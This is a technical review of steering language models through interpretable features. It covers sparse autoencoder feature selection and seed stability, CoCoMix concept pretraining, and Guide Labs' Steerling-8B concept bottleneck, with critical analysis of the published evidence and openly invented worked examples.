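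AxBench avoids that problem by having a language model judge the text. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the benchmark's published SAE results, but their own rerun without filtering already beat those results. Compared with that rerun, the strictest filter raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (1.9 times as high) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (1.2 times as high). Jørgensen and Hansen found only a modest benefit from the output score once they had labelled features with human tags, so better labels may achieve some of the same effect.

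### Interpretability and steering in 90 dictionaries

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether SAEs with clearer features are better for steering. They compared 90 SAEs, covering three models, five architectures and six levels of sparsity. They gave each SAE an interpretability score of the kind described above and an AxBench steering score based on 100 features with ten instructions each.

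They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the more interpretable SAE steers better in every pair, −1 if it steers worse in every pair, and 0 if the two outcomes are equally common. Over all 4,005 pairs, τ was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs. The link was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, with a τ of 0.54 at around 50 active features per token. At around 520 active features, τ was −0.22, but its sign is uncertain because the interval runs from −0.59 to 0.16.

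Wang and colleagues then kept only the features that looked best for steering. Their criterion, Δ Token Confidence, is the change in the log-probability of the model's most likely next token when someone amplifies the feature. It doesn't use a word list, so it avoids one weakness of the output score. The steering scores were:

| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
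| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Δ Token Confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The new criterion beats the output score by about 30% on average. The abstract's figure of 52.52% is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over no selection. The comparison may slightly overstate the new criterion's advantage, because the procedure tries several groups of features and keeps the best one for each SAE.

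After this selection, τ fell to 0.08, with an interval that includes zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is no guide to steering among the most useful features, but their data support a narrower claim, that choosing an SAE for its interpretability score is a poor way to get good steering. We should expect the correlation to weaken somewhat, because the interpretability score still describes the whole SAE while the steering score now describes only a small selection of its features. Whether a clearly labelled feature steers better than a vaguely labelled one in the same SAE is a separate question.

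### Cleaning a labelled direction

SAE features can also improve a direction that comes from labelled examples. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, start with positive and negative texts and encode their activations. They score each feature by how well it separates the groups:

score = |average on positives − average on negatives| / (sum of the two variances)

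One method is to multiply the k highest-scoring features by a factor m, leave the others unchanged, decode, and add back the reconstruction error. The next step is to compute a difference in means or train a probe on the altered activations, then steer with the resulting direction as usual.

In the earlier example, where urgent messages came mostly from a hospital, the difference in means was (1, 1.6), with urgency first and medicine second. Suppose an SAE has one clean feature for each. Urgency separates the two groups perfectly and medicine only mostly, so urgency scores higher. With k = 1 and m = 10, only the urgency part grows tenfold. The direction becomes (10, 1.6), and its cosine with the medical axis falls from 0.85 to 0.16. The medical part is still there, but it is now small relative to urgency. With k = 2, both parts grow tenfold and the direction is as skewed as before. Zhao and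 colleagues tried values of k from 50 to 50,000, so the features they amplified could easily include a leaked topic.

They tested six concepts on Llama-3.1-8B with 50 prompts each, and counted how many more answers went in the desired direction with steering than without it. For differences in means, cleaning raised this success rate from 20% to 36% for political speech and from 18% to 24% for sycophancy. For probes, cleaning raised it from 6% to 20% for corrigibility. The abstract gives gains of 4–16%, but these are percentage points, and the smallest gain in the results is 2 points, or one answer out of 50. The method also has two extra settings to tune, which gives it more chances to find a good result. Amplifying the other features instead usually lowered success, as one would expect if they carried mostly noise.

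### Whether the features belong to the model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that the features an SAE learns depend heavily on its seed, the number that determines its random starting weights. In an SAE with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. The seed should hardly matter if SAEs find the features a model really uses. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE's features are one useful way to divide up the activations and shouldn't be taken as a complete list of what the model uses.

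In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations to see which features reappear across runs. They counted a feature as reappearing if another run contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. Features reappeared in about 75% of runs on average, but most reappeared either almost every time or almost never. Removing stable features harmed the SAE's reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features responded mainly to surface patterns such as fragments of words. Together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so different seeds seem to divide up one region in different ways. GPT-2 is small and this dictionary had only 16,384 features, which may be why features reappeared more often than in Llama.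 But anyone who can train a second SAE can check whether the feature they want to steer reappears.

A more basic worry is that an SAE may score well without having learned much. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with parts frozen at random values alongside ordinary ones. An SAE with completely random decoder directions matched a fully trained one at identifying topics and sentiment from a single feature, with both scoring 0.70. Another version, whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for full training. It also did as well as full training, or slightly better, on a test of editing one fact without changing related ones, such as changing Paris's country to Japan while keeping its language as French. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly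 Initialized Transformers*, randomised the language model instead, and SAEs trained on it still gave similarly interpretable features. A high interpretability score therefore can't show that a feature reflects anything the model learned.

The results for editing are less damaging than they look, because a cosine of 0.8 is a loose restriction in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction that starts out perpendicular to a real concept can turn until its cosine with that concept is 0.6 without breaking the limit. Learning the directions does help on those tests. With completely random directions, the editing score fell to 0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74 for full training, and explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

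Some of the ties may also arise because the tests aren't sensitive enough. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, and found that two of its measures failed and the others were noisy and poor at telling SAEs apart. These flaws weaken both the case against trained SAEs from random baselines and the evidence that trained SAEs are any good. Noise in the interpretability scores could also have pulled the correlation in the 90-SAE study towards zero. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, and leave open whether the method works.

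Steering depends more directly on whether intervening on "the same" feature from two seeds has the same effect. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in models that process images. Li removed a feature, then separately removed its closest match from an SAE with another seed, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the changes differed by no more than half the size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the SAE. When the second SAE had random directions, none of 9,600 pairs passed, so trained features have effects that random ones don't reproduce. But similar directions didn't guarantee a pass. In the setting with the lowest pass rate, 208 of the 512 pairs with closely matching encoder and decoder directions failed.

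## Training a model to predict concepts as it writes

Researchers can use labelled examples or sparse autoencoders to find directions for concepts in a trained model, but the model may not rely on those directions. An alternative is to make concepts part of the training task. The model learns to predict which concepts matter for the next word, and its later layers receive those predictions as input. Editing a prediction therefore changes an input that the later layers have learned to use.

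Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta built a model of this kind with a method they call Continuous Concept Mixing, or CoCoMix (*LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, 2025). Most of their experiments concern how quickly the model learns. They also say in the abstract that the method offers "a transparent way to guide the model's internal reasoning process", but they give much less evidence for this.

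### From GPT-2's features to an inserted vector

The concepts come from a smaller, older model, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. An SAE trained on the sixth of its 12 layers has 32,768 features, and only the 32 strongest are active at each token. Tack and colleagues run GPT-2 over the training text and pick four features at each token as labels for the new model.

A strongly active feature may have little to do with the next word. In an article about concerts, a feature for ticket sales could be active throughout without helping to predict that the next word is "www". Tack and colleagues therefore rank features by an attribution score, which multiplies a feature's strength c by an estimate of how much a small change in c would affect the prediction of the real next word x:

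a = c × (gradient of −log P(x) with respect to c)

Here c is the strength before the SAE sets the weaker features to zero, so a feature outside the top 32 can still become a label. With the sign as published, the formula gives the highest scores to features that make the real next word less likely. Since the stated aim is to find the concepts that matter most for predicting that word, the example below uses the opposite sign.

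The new model is a transformer with an extra linear layer M, the prediction head, attached partway up. The head turns the activation h at each token into one logit per concept:

z = Mh

A softmax over these logits gives each concept a probability. The concept loss is low when the four labels have high probabilities:

concept loss = −(log P(label 1) + … + log P(label 4)) / 4

The model then keeps its 32 largest logits, sets the rest to zero and compresses the result into a single vector:

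ĉ = W TopK(z) + b

The compression layer W has one column per concept, so ĉ is a sum of columns, each multiplied by its concept's logit, plus a constant b. It has the same length as an activation. The model inserts it into the sequence as an extra position, and the remaining layers process:

h₁, ĉ₁, h₂, ĉ₂, …, h_t, ĉ_t

Attention modules can read an inserted vector just as they would a token. Training minimises the usual next-token loss plus 0.1 times the concept loss. GPT-2 and its SAE only supply labels during training, so the finished model runs without them.

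For an invented example, suppose the text "You can buy tickets at" continues with "www". To keep the numbers small, there are only four concepts, two labels per token and two logits to keep. The third column gives the effect of one more unit of the feature on GPT-2's log-probability for "www":

| Concept | Strength in GPT-2 | Effect per unit | Attribution | New model's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
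| Ticket sales | 3.0 | +0.1 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Website address | 2.0 | +0.9 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Phone | 1.0 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Month or year | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |

Ticket sales is the strongest feature, but the labels are website address and phone. The new model's softmax gives these labels probabilities of 64% and 9%, so the concept loss is (0.44 + 2.44) / 2 = 1.44, which adds 0.144 to the total loss. In training, the concept loss mainly pushes the phone logit up and the ticket logit down.

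The compression step ignores the labels and uses the model's own two largest logits, for website address and ticket sales. If their columns in W are (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), and b is zero, then:

ĉ = 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 0.5) = (3, 1)

Someone who doubles the website logit changes the inserted vector to (6, 1), and the later layers take it from there.

### What the extra training target gained

Tack and colleagues trained models with 69 million, 386 million and 1.38 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text. They compared the models' perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next word. The largest CoCoMix model matched an ordinary model's perplexity with about 43 billion (21.5%) fewer tokens.

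This reduces the amount of training text needed, but probably not the computation. In the largest model, 18 of the 24 layers come after the insertion and handle twice as many positions. A rough count of the multiplications suggests about two-thirds more computation per token, so the model would need around 30% more computation in total to reach the same perplexity. The same count for the smallest model gives 17% more per token, which matches the figure on Paper Notes, an unofficial summary site.

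In shorter runs of 20 billion tokens, the largest model averaged 49.7% on five tests of common sense and basic science, compared with 48.7% for ordinary training. Distillation, in which the new model also learns to imitate GPT-2's next-word probabilities, reached 49.1%. At 386 million parameters, average perplexity over three datasets fell from 24.2 to 21.4, mostly because of a drop from 26.3 to 19.3 on one of them, LAMBADA.

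To see which parts of the method mattered, Tack and colleagues trained variants of the smallest model:

- Choosing labels by attribution improved data efficiency by 17.5% compared with choosing the strongest features.
- Training the model to predict GPT-2's whole activation, without the SAE, made it worse.
- Predicting concepts without inserting them helped a little, and inserting a vector without the concept loss had limited effect. The two together worked best.

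The inserted positions also give the later layers more room to compute, which might help regardless of what the positions contain. To test this, the researchers tried pause tokens, learned vectors that go in the same places but carry no predictions about the text. Paper Notes lists a perplexity of 25.3 for the ordinary model, 25.1 for pause tokens and 24.7 for CoCoMix, so the extra positions might explain about a third of the gain.

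Tack and colleagues also compared inserting the concept vector with adding it to the token's activation, as h + ĉ. Both methods beat ordinary training, and insertion did better. They suggest this is because the model can distinguish the concept as a separate piece of information.

For steering, though, insertion makes it harder to predict the size of an effect before making the edit. Madsen and colleagues call this predictability "agreement". If the model adds the vector, raising a concept's logit by 2 moves the activation by exactly twice that concept's column in W, as with any steering vector. If the model inserts the vector, the change can affect other positions only through attention, and how much they attend to it varies from sentence to sentence.

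These experiments compare models trained in different ways, so they give good evidence that predicted concepts help a model learn, but only indirect evidence of how much a finished model relies on them. A more direct test would be to replace the trained model's inserted vectors with an average vector and measure how much worse the model performs. Tack and colleagues don't report such a test.

### The website test

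Tack and colleagues tested steering on the 386-million-parameter model by multiplying the logit of one predicted concept by constants from −10 to 10 as the model wrote. They also raised the same feature in GPT-2's own SAE to check that it had a similar effect in GPT-2, which had supplied the labels.

The prompt was "The best platform for buying tickets is the". Without steering, CoCoMix generated a garbled sentence about a ticketing system, and GPT-2 generated "iphone app". When the researchers strengthened a concept they describe as related to website addresses, CoCoMix's output named Ticketmaster.com as the best platform, and GPT-2's named "urchin-cheers.com".

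So the logit can affect what the model writes, and this concept seems to mean roughly the same thing in the new model as in GPT-2. In this example, the later layers use the head's output, although training could have produced a head that predicts GPT-2's features well but whose output the later layers don't use.

The paper prints eight steered outputs from CoCoMix, covering six concepts and two prompts. Six clearly contain the concept. In one of the other two, "phone" was raised after the prompt "Latent concept modeling is a", and CoCoMix wrote about a relational database, while GPT-2 wrote about an Android device. In the other, raising "aggressive tone" produced "thing? I'm not sure what is going on here." Raising "year/month" produced "the end of the year", but the rest of that passage was barely readable.

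The eight printed CoCoMix examples can't establish a success rate, because readers don't know how many others the researchers looked at. By comparison, in Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, a judge model scored 2,000 outputs from the company's own concept-based model, Steerling-8B. The CoCoMix examples also don't show how often the words appear without steering. A prompt about the best platform for buying tickets could easily lead to a mention of a website, and GPT-2 mentioned an iPhone app before anyone raised its "phone" feature.

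There is also no control that raises a randomly chosen concept by the same factor, which would show how often any large disturbance makes the model write a web address. Tack and colleagues describe using the second prompt to see whether they could identify and steer new concepts, so they may have named some concepts partly from what steering them produced. If so, a match between name and output is weak evidence.

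Multiplication is also an awkward way to edit a logit. Unlike an SAE strength of zero, a logit of zero doesn't mean that the concept is absent, since adding 5 to all the logits would leave every concept's probability unchanged. If the website logit is −1, multiplying it by 10 gives −10 and makes the concept less likely to reach the top 32. If the edit comes before the model picks its largest logits, multiplying the website logit of 3 in the ticket example by either −1 or −10 drops the concept out of the top two, so the two settings give identical results. Setting the logit to a fixed value would make the strength of the edit much clearer.

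The examples all check whether the text contains words or a tone that fit the concept. The model could manage this by making a family of words more likely, so none of the examples tests reasoning. A better test would raise a concept that should change the answer to a question without appearing in that answer. For instance, raising "France" should change which capital the model names, and writing "France" more often wouldn't count. However, a model of this size may not have much reasoning to steer. After 20 billion tokens, the 386-million-parameter version scored 52.3% on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, where guessing gives 50%.

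When Tack and colleagues published the paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026, the abstract still contained the claim about guiding internal reasoning.

### Whether a prediction reflects the model's own computation

Each label records which concepts mattered when GPT-2 predicted the next word. The new model can be more than ten times as large and may arrive at the same word in a different way. Its prediction head could therefore predict the labels accurately without showing much about how the new model works. The labels also depend on the SAE's random seed, so with another seed the new model would have learned to predict a somewhat different set of concepts.

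The origin of the labels matters because the later layers may not respond to each prediction as its name suggests. The prediction goes back into the model, unlike a probe's output, but the concept loss applies only to the head's logits. The next-token loss determines how the later layers use those logits, and it rewards any use that improves prediction.

Each token has four labels, but 32 logits go into the inserted vector, so at least 28 of them belong to concepts that aren't labels for that token. Training can adjust the exact values of these logits to carry whatever information helps predict the next word. As with the "sports" variable, turning down a predicted concept may therefore also change something its name doesn't mention.

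A more serious doubt is that the later layers could use only the tokens' own activations, h, which stay in the sequence beside the inserted vectors. Because the head is linear and W compresses only what the head produces, ĉ holds no information that wasn't already in h.

This matters most when someone wants to remove a concept. Suppose the text so far is "Visit our site at www." and a researcher sets the website logit to zero. The tokens "site" and "www" are still there, so the model will probably still write an address. Raising the website concept in an unrelated text is easier, because the inserted vector adds something new. Success at raising concepts therefore doesn't imply success at removing them, and the published examples only show concepts being raised.

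The ablations are evidence that the model makes at least some use of its inserted vectors, because a model that ignored them should gain no more from them than from pause tokens. But the ablations don't measure how much any particular decision depends on the concepts. If a monitoring tool displayed the predicted concepts and "website address" was missing, the model could still be about to write a website address.

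The compression layer gives a third reason for doubt. Tack and colleagues measured the length of each concept's column in W and found that 5.8% of the columns, or about 1,900, were shorter than 0.01. The model still predicts these concepts, and they would still show up on a monitor, but changing one would barely alter the inserted vector. With a column of length 0.01, raising a concept's logit from 5 to 50 moves the vector by only 0.45. Tack and colleagues see this as an advantage because it suggests that the model has learned to ignore concepts from GPT-2 that don't help it.

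This is the easiest of the three problems to handle, since anyone with the weights can list these concepts and leave them out. A long column doesn't prove that a concept has influence, though, because the later layers may attend only weakly to the position, or the effects of several concepts may cancel out. In the 386-million-parameter model, W has 32,768 columns in a space of 1,024 dimensions, so many different combinations of concepts produce nearly the same vector.

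### Other things researchers call concepts

Later papers also train models to predict "concepts", but they use the word for quite different things and don't settle the doubts about CoCoMix. To steer with a concept, a person needs both the variable and the description in Madsen and colleagues' definition. CoCoMix has a variable for every concept and names for at least some of them.

*Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes ConceptLM, a model in which a concept is a learned code for a chunk of four tokens. The model averages the activations of the four tokens, cuts the result into segments and matches each segment to one of 64 learned vectors. A small stack of layers predicts the next chunk's code as a weighted mixture of those vectors, and the model adds the prediction to the token activations.

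A person could change the mixture but wouldn't know what to expect, because the codes have no names. One could try to label them from the text that activates them, as with SAE features. Liu and colleagues measured prediction and benchmark scores but didn't test steering. Their models matched the largest ordinary GPT-2 model using 76% of the training tokens. In a smaller experiment, the full method averaged 40.3% on nine tasks, while the same architecture reached 39.6% with only the ordinary next-token loss. An extra channel can apparently help a model somewhat even without training to predict concepts. Liu and colleagues mention CoCoMix as related work but don't compare their method with it.

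Meta's earlier Large Concept Model, which Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Large Concept Models*, works with larger units of text. Each concept is a whole sentence, represented by a list of numbers in an existing system called SONAR that covers up to 200 languages. The model predicts the numbers for the next sentence. Researchers can alter that prediction, and any change could affect the whole sentence. But the numbers together represent everything the sentence expresses, so there is no separate entry for "website address" or "medical emergency". To steer a single concept, someone would first have to find its direction in that space, using the methods described in earlier sections and facing the same problems.

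*Conceptizer* (Zheng and Shani, 2026) has the opposite limitation. It defines a concept as a fixed set of words that can replace one another in some context. Concept 1450, for example, includes "safety", "protection" and "security". The researchers collected synonyms from language models and a dictionary database, used another language model to check whether they fitted the sentence, and grouped the results into 9,061 concepts. These concepts have the clearest names of the four, since anyone can read the list of words.

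Conceptizer uses concepts only in training. It splits each token's predicted probability evenly among the concepts the token belongs to, adds up the probability for each concept, and rewards the model for giving probability to the right one. After "practice the following sun", a model can get credit for "protection" even if the original text has "safety". The finished model works exactly like an ordinary one and has no concept variable to edit. Someone could still raise the logits of every word in concept 1450, but that would only make those words more likely.

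Zheng and Shani included the kind of control that the CoCoMix steering test lacks. They trained other models in the same way but gave each training position the synonyms from an unrelated position. Across nine models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Conceptizer gave suitable synonyms 1.5 to 2.0 times as much probability as this control did, so the meanings in the concept sets had an effect beyond that of adding a training target. They describe CoCoMix only to contrast its definition of a concept with theirs, and don't retest its steering.

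## Routing a model's output through named concepts

CoCoMix places its predicted concepts alongside the ordinary activations, so the later layers can predict the next word without using the concepts. A concept bottleneck, at least in its original form, prevents this by computing scores for a list of named concepts and passing only those scores forward to produce the answer.

Koh and colleagues introduced the design for classifiers in 2020. For example, a network could score a photograph of a bird for "hooked beak", "yellow breast" and a hundred other traits, and a simple second function would choose the species from those scores alone. Training needs labels for both the traits and the species, with a loss for each. If the second function is linear, each species' score is a weighted sum of trait scores. A person can then see how much the beak score contributed and correct it if it is wrong.

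Text is harder, because no list of concepts covers everything that helps predict a word. In 2024 Aya Ismail, a co-founder of Guide Labs, and other researchers adapted the bottleneck to generative models. They added unlabeled concepts that could be trained to capture whatever the named ones missed. Madsen and colleagues also mention a 2025 language-model version by Sun and colleagues, which used short concept lists for narrow tasks, such as "business" and "sport" for sorting news articles. Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, released in February 2026, is a general language model with 8 billion parameters and tens of thousands of named concepts.

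### A library of 33,732 concepts

Guide Labs first needed concept labels for more than a trillion tokens of text. Madsen and colleagues split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks and had a language model describe each chunk in free-form tags. They grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. This left 33,606 concepts, such as "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations". They added 126 labels for tone, demographic references and alignment-related content. They then trained a smaller model to assign the labels and used it to annotate about 11 billion chunks.

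The resulting labels are rough. A judge model rated their relevance on text the smaller model hadn't trained on, and the average was 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means the concept is moderately present.

A language model wrote the names, so Madsen and colleagues checked them with people. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words that are unusually common in text with that label and asked nine people to name what the words had in common. People judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, and that the words were incoherent in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, eight people then rated several possible names without knowing where each came from. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names other people had written averaged 3.50. The names of two kinds of similar but wrong concepts averaged 2.72 and 2.08.

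The names therefore describe the labelled text fairly well. But the word lists came from that text, not from Steerling, so the study can't show that the model's variable called "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations" stands for landlords and tenants.

### One sum for each possible word

Steerling doesn't write strictly from left to right. It is a diffusion model, which starts with a block of 64 blanks, fills in the position where its prediction is most confident, and repeats this until the block is full. For each blank, 32 transformer layers compute a final activation h. Two small networks then read h. One gives each named concept a strength k between 0 and 1, and the other gives a strength u to each of 101,196 "discovered" concepts, which have no labels in training. Every concept also has its own learned direction. The model adds up the directions, weighted by strength, and keeps whatever is left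 of h as a residual:

named part = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + …

discovered part = u₁U₁ + u₂U₂ + …

residual = h − named part − discovered part

The three parts together go to the output weights W. Since this last step only multiplies and adds, the logit of each token y splits exactly:

logit(y) = named part · W(y) + discovered part · W(y) + residual · W(y)

Each named concept adds its strength times the dot product of its direction with W(y) to the logit for y. The finished model uses only the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest discovered ones, so each logit is the sum of at most 160 concept contributions and the residual.

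For an invented example, take the text "My landlord kept my deposit, so I rang a ___" and compare two possible words:

| Part of the sum | Strength | "lawyer" | "plumber" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenancy law (named) | 0.9 | 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 | 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 |
| Home repairs (named) | 0.3 | 0.3 × (−1) = −0.3 | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 |
| Occupations (discovered) | 0.8 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
| Residual | | 0.4 | 0.3 |
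| Logit | | 3.6 | 1.4 |

Setting tenancy law to zero lowers "lawyer" to 0.9 and raises "plumber" to 2.3. "Lawyer" goes from nine times as likely as "plumber" to a quarter as likely. A reader can work this out from the table without rerunning the model.

The residual has to keep its old value during the edit. It is whatever the concepts don't account for, so recalculating it would add back exactly the amount the edit removed, and neither logit would change.

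"Plumber" rose because the tenancy law concept had been making a negative contribution to its logit. Madsen and colleagues saw the same side effect when they subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, which promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". They now subtract only the positive contributions. In the example, "lawyer" would still fall to 0.9, but "plumber" would stay at 1.4. This method edits the logits directly, though, and no setting of the concept's strength would produce the same result.

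### How training fills in the sum

Four losses determine what each part of the sum contains:

- The language-modelling loss rewards correct predictions for the blanks.
- The concept loss compares the named concepts' strengths with the labels. A label applies to a whole chunk, so the model combines a concept's strengths across the chunk's blanks as P = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…. Strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give a probability of 0.78 that the concept appears somewhere.
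- The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to match what remains of h after subtracting the labelled concepts.
- The independence loss penalises correlation between the named and discovered parts, which discourages them from carrying the same information.

Training also removes the residual at random, at a rate of 10% in the main run and 30% later. Without this, the model could put nearly everything into the residual and barely use the concepts.

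### The five conditions

Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training gives it five properties. Two of these, agreement and validity, are the conditions for a faithful account, and the other three concern the variables and their names.

| Condition | Requirement | Status in Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The concept variables take part in computing the output | Built in, according to Madsen and colleagues |
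| Agreement | The contributions predict the effect of an edit | Exact for edits to the final sum; needs measuring for earlier edits |
| Validity | Training has prepared the model for the edited state | Partly trained; needs checking for each kind of edit |
| Interpretation | Each description matches its variable | Needs measuring |
| Coverage | The concepts account for a set share of the prediction | Needs measuring |

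The case for calling Steerling's concepts native to the model is weaker than it looks. When we add the three parts of the sum, the named and discovered parts cancel and leave h, as Madsen and colleagues note in an appendix. By the published equations, an unedited model therefore gives the same logits whatever strengths the two small networks produce. An SAE on the last layer of any ordinary model would also give an exact sum if its reconstruction error were kept as an extra term. Steerling differs in its training, which sometimes left out the residual so that the output had to come from the concepts alone. Experiments are needed to measure how well the concepts work without the residual.

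Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual made only a small difference on several benchmarks. This is the best evidence that the model gets most of what it needs from its concepts, at least on those tests. But those concepts include the discovered ones, which stayed in place and whose meanings a person can't look up in the library.

After training, Guide Labs names each discovered concept from the words its direction favours most. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples such as British spelling, "you" in six languages and broken Unicode characters. Most discovered concepts score between 0.20 and 0.30 on the company's coherence measure, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for those named before training. To save memory, Guide Labs restricts all 101,196 directions to a 256-dimensional subspace, so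 many of them must overlap heavily.

Madsen and colleagues measure coverage by dividing the absolute size of each part's contribution to a logit by the total. The residual's share was 12.4% after the second stage of training and 10.7% after instruction tuning. The remaining 88–89% combines named and discovered concepts, so it doesn't show how much of the prediction a person could trace to the library.

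A small residual can also determine which word the model predicts. Suppose the text is "Three boxes of four pens make ___" and the concepts contribute 9 to the logits of both "twelve" and "fifteen", because both are plausible number words. If the residual adds 1 to "twelve" and subtracts 1 from "fifteen", coverage is 90% for each word, but only the residual separates them. Comparing contributions to the difference between the two logits would be more informative than average coverage.

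The evidence on interpretation is also indirect. A judge model rated how well each concept's name matches the words its direction promotes, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. This rating doesn't cover when the concept is active. The concept loss should measure that, but its value of 0.002 is hard to interpret. Each chunk has about eight labels from a library of 33,732, so a model that gave every concept the same tiny probability would already score about 0.0023. The release announcement gives a more useful figure, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting named concepts in new text.

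### What the bottleneck costs

Removing the residual would force all information through the concept bottleneck. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier design without a residual. Madsen and colleagues later compared the two designs in a smaller model and kept the residual. Without it, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36, where guessing gives 0.25.

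Steerling is weaker than many models of its size. It averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with a mean of 57.8% for six open models from 2023 to 2025, which ranged from 48.2% (Llama 2 7B) to 67.3% (OLMo 2 7B). Those models used between 2 and 16 times as much computation in training as Steerling. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, when Steerling averaged 33.6% on a partly different set of six benchmarks and five of the same model families averaged 45.4%.

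This comparison can't show how much the concepts themselves hurt performance, because the models also differ in data, computation and method of generation. Madsen and colleagues therefore trained smaller models with and without the concept module on the same data. As computation increased, loss fell slightly faster in the models with concepts. They attribute this to the fixed size of the library, which makes up about 89% of the smallest model but only 4% of Steerling. These runs gave no sign that the concepts hurt performance more at larger scale, but the largest used only about 1/250 of Steerling's computation. Nobody has trained an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without concepts.

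### Training the model to respond to steering

Guide Labs usually steers towards a concept by adding the concept's direction to the activation at every blank, from a chosen layer onwards, rather than by editing the final sum. This is much like using any other steering vector, except that the direction is one of the model's own parameters, so nobody has to estimate it from examples.

This worked poorly after the main training run. About a third of the concepts, mostly rare ones, never became active at any strength, and steering made the text noticeably worse. Madsen and colleagues concluded that the model could not respond to injected concepts because it had never been exposed to them, which is a failure of validity.

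They addressed this in a second stage of training on 150 billion tokens, known as mid-training. Near its start, they inserted four short phases that used about 400 million tokens of text, with labels showing which individual tokens express each concept. In these phases, they injected a concept's direction at the blanks where it belonged and added two losses. One rewards the model for giving the injected concept a high strength in the concept module:

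respond loss = average of −log k

The other rewards it for choosing words that are characteristic of the concept:

express loss = average of −log P(any characteristic word)

A judge model evaluated steering on 72 random concepts by giving each text two ratings from 0 to 2, one for how clearly it expressed the concept and one for how well it read. The harmonic mean of the two ratings is low if either is low.

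| Model | Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the main run | No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After the main run | Concept named in prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After the main run | Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After mid-training | Steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Mid-training also changed the data, the masking and much else. To separate the effect of the steering phases, Madsen and colleagues ran a shorter version of mid-training on 10 billion tokens with and without them. Without the phases, the concept score was 1.208 and the quality score was 0.989. With them, the scores were 1.244 and 1.139, so the phases mainly helped the model stay readable while steered. The gains are plausible but modest, and the results have no margins of error.

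Scores also depend heavily on the test. In a test of 100 concepts with 20 prompts each, Guide Labs reported in February 2026 that steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to only 0.783, while the quality score fell from 1.633 to 1.371.

The two added losses also make the results harder to interpret. After this training, a high strength for an injected concept shows that the model has learned to report injections, and the appearance of the concept's characteristic words in steered text is what the express loss rewarded. Neither result shows that the model now reasons differently about the subject.

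### The 32 layers before the sum

By the time Steerling computes its concept strengths, all 32 layers have finished and the model has done whatever reasoning it does for that position. The sum can show that the tenancy law concept pushed the output towards "lawyer", but not why that concept was active or whether an earlier layer processed the sentence incorrectly. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit. They promise exact answers to particular attribution questions and don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

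The same limit applies to control. Changing a concept's strength in Steerling's final sum has an exactly predictable effect on which words are likely at that position, but it can affect the model's reasoning only afterwards, when the model processes the words it has written. Injecting a direction at an earlier layer can change the computation itself, but then the sum no longer reliably predicts the effect, as in the ambulance example.

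### Concept leakage

Leakage happens when a variable carries information that its description leaves out, like the "sports" variable that also encoded gender. Steerling's use of labels allows this. Suppose a chunk has the label "tenancy law" and one blank already gives that concept a strength of 0.99. Whether a second blank gives it a strength of 0.1 or 0.9, the concept loss is tiny, because the chunk's combined probability is 0.991 or 0.999. Training can therefore set the second strength to whatever helps predict the next word, and it might come to indicate that the landlord is a company.

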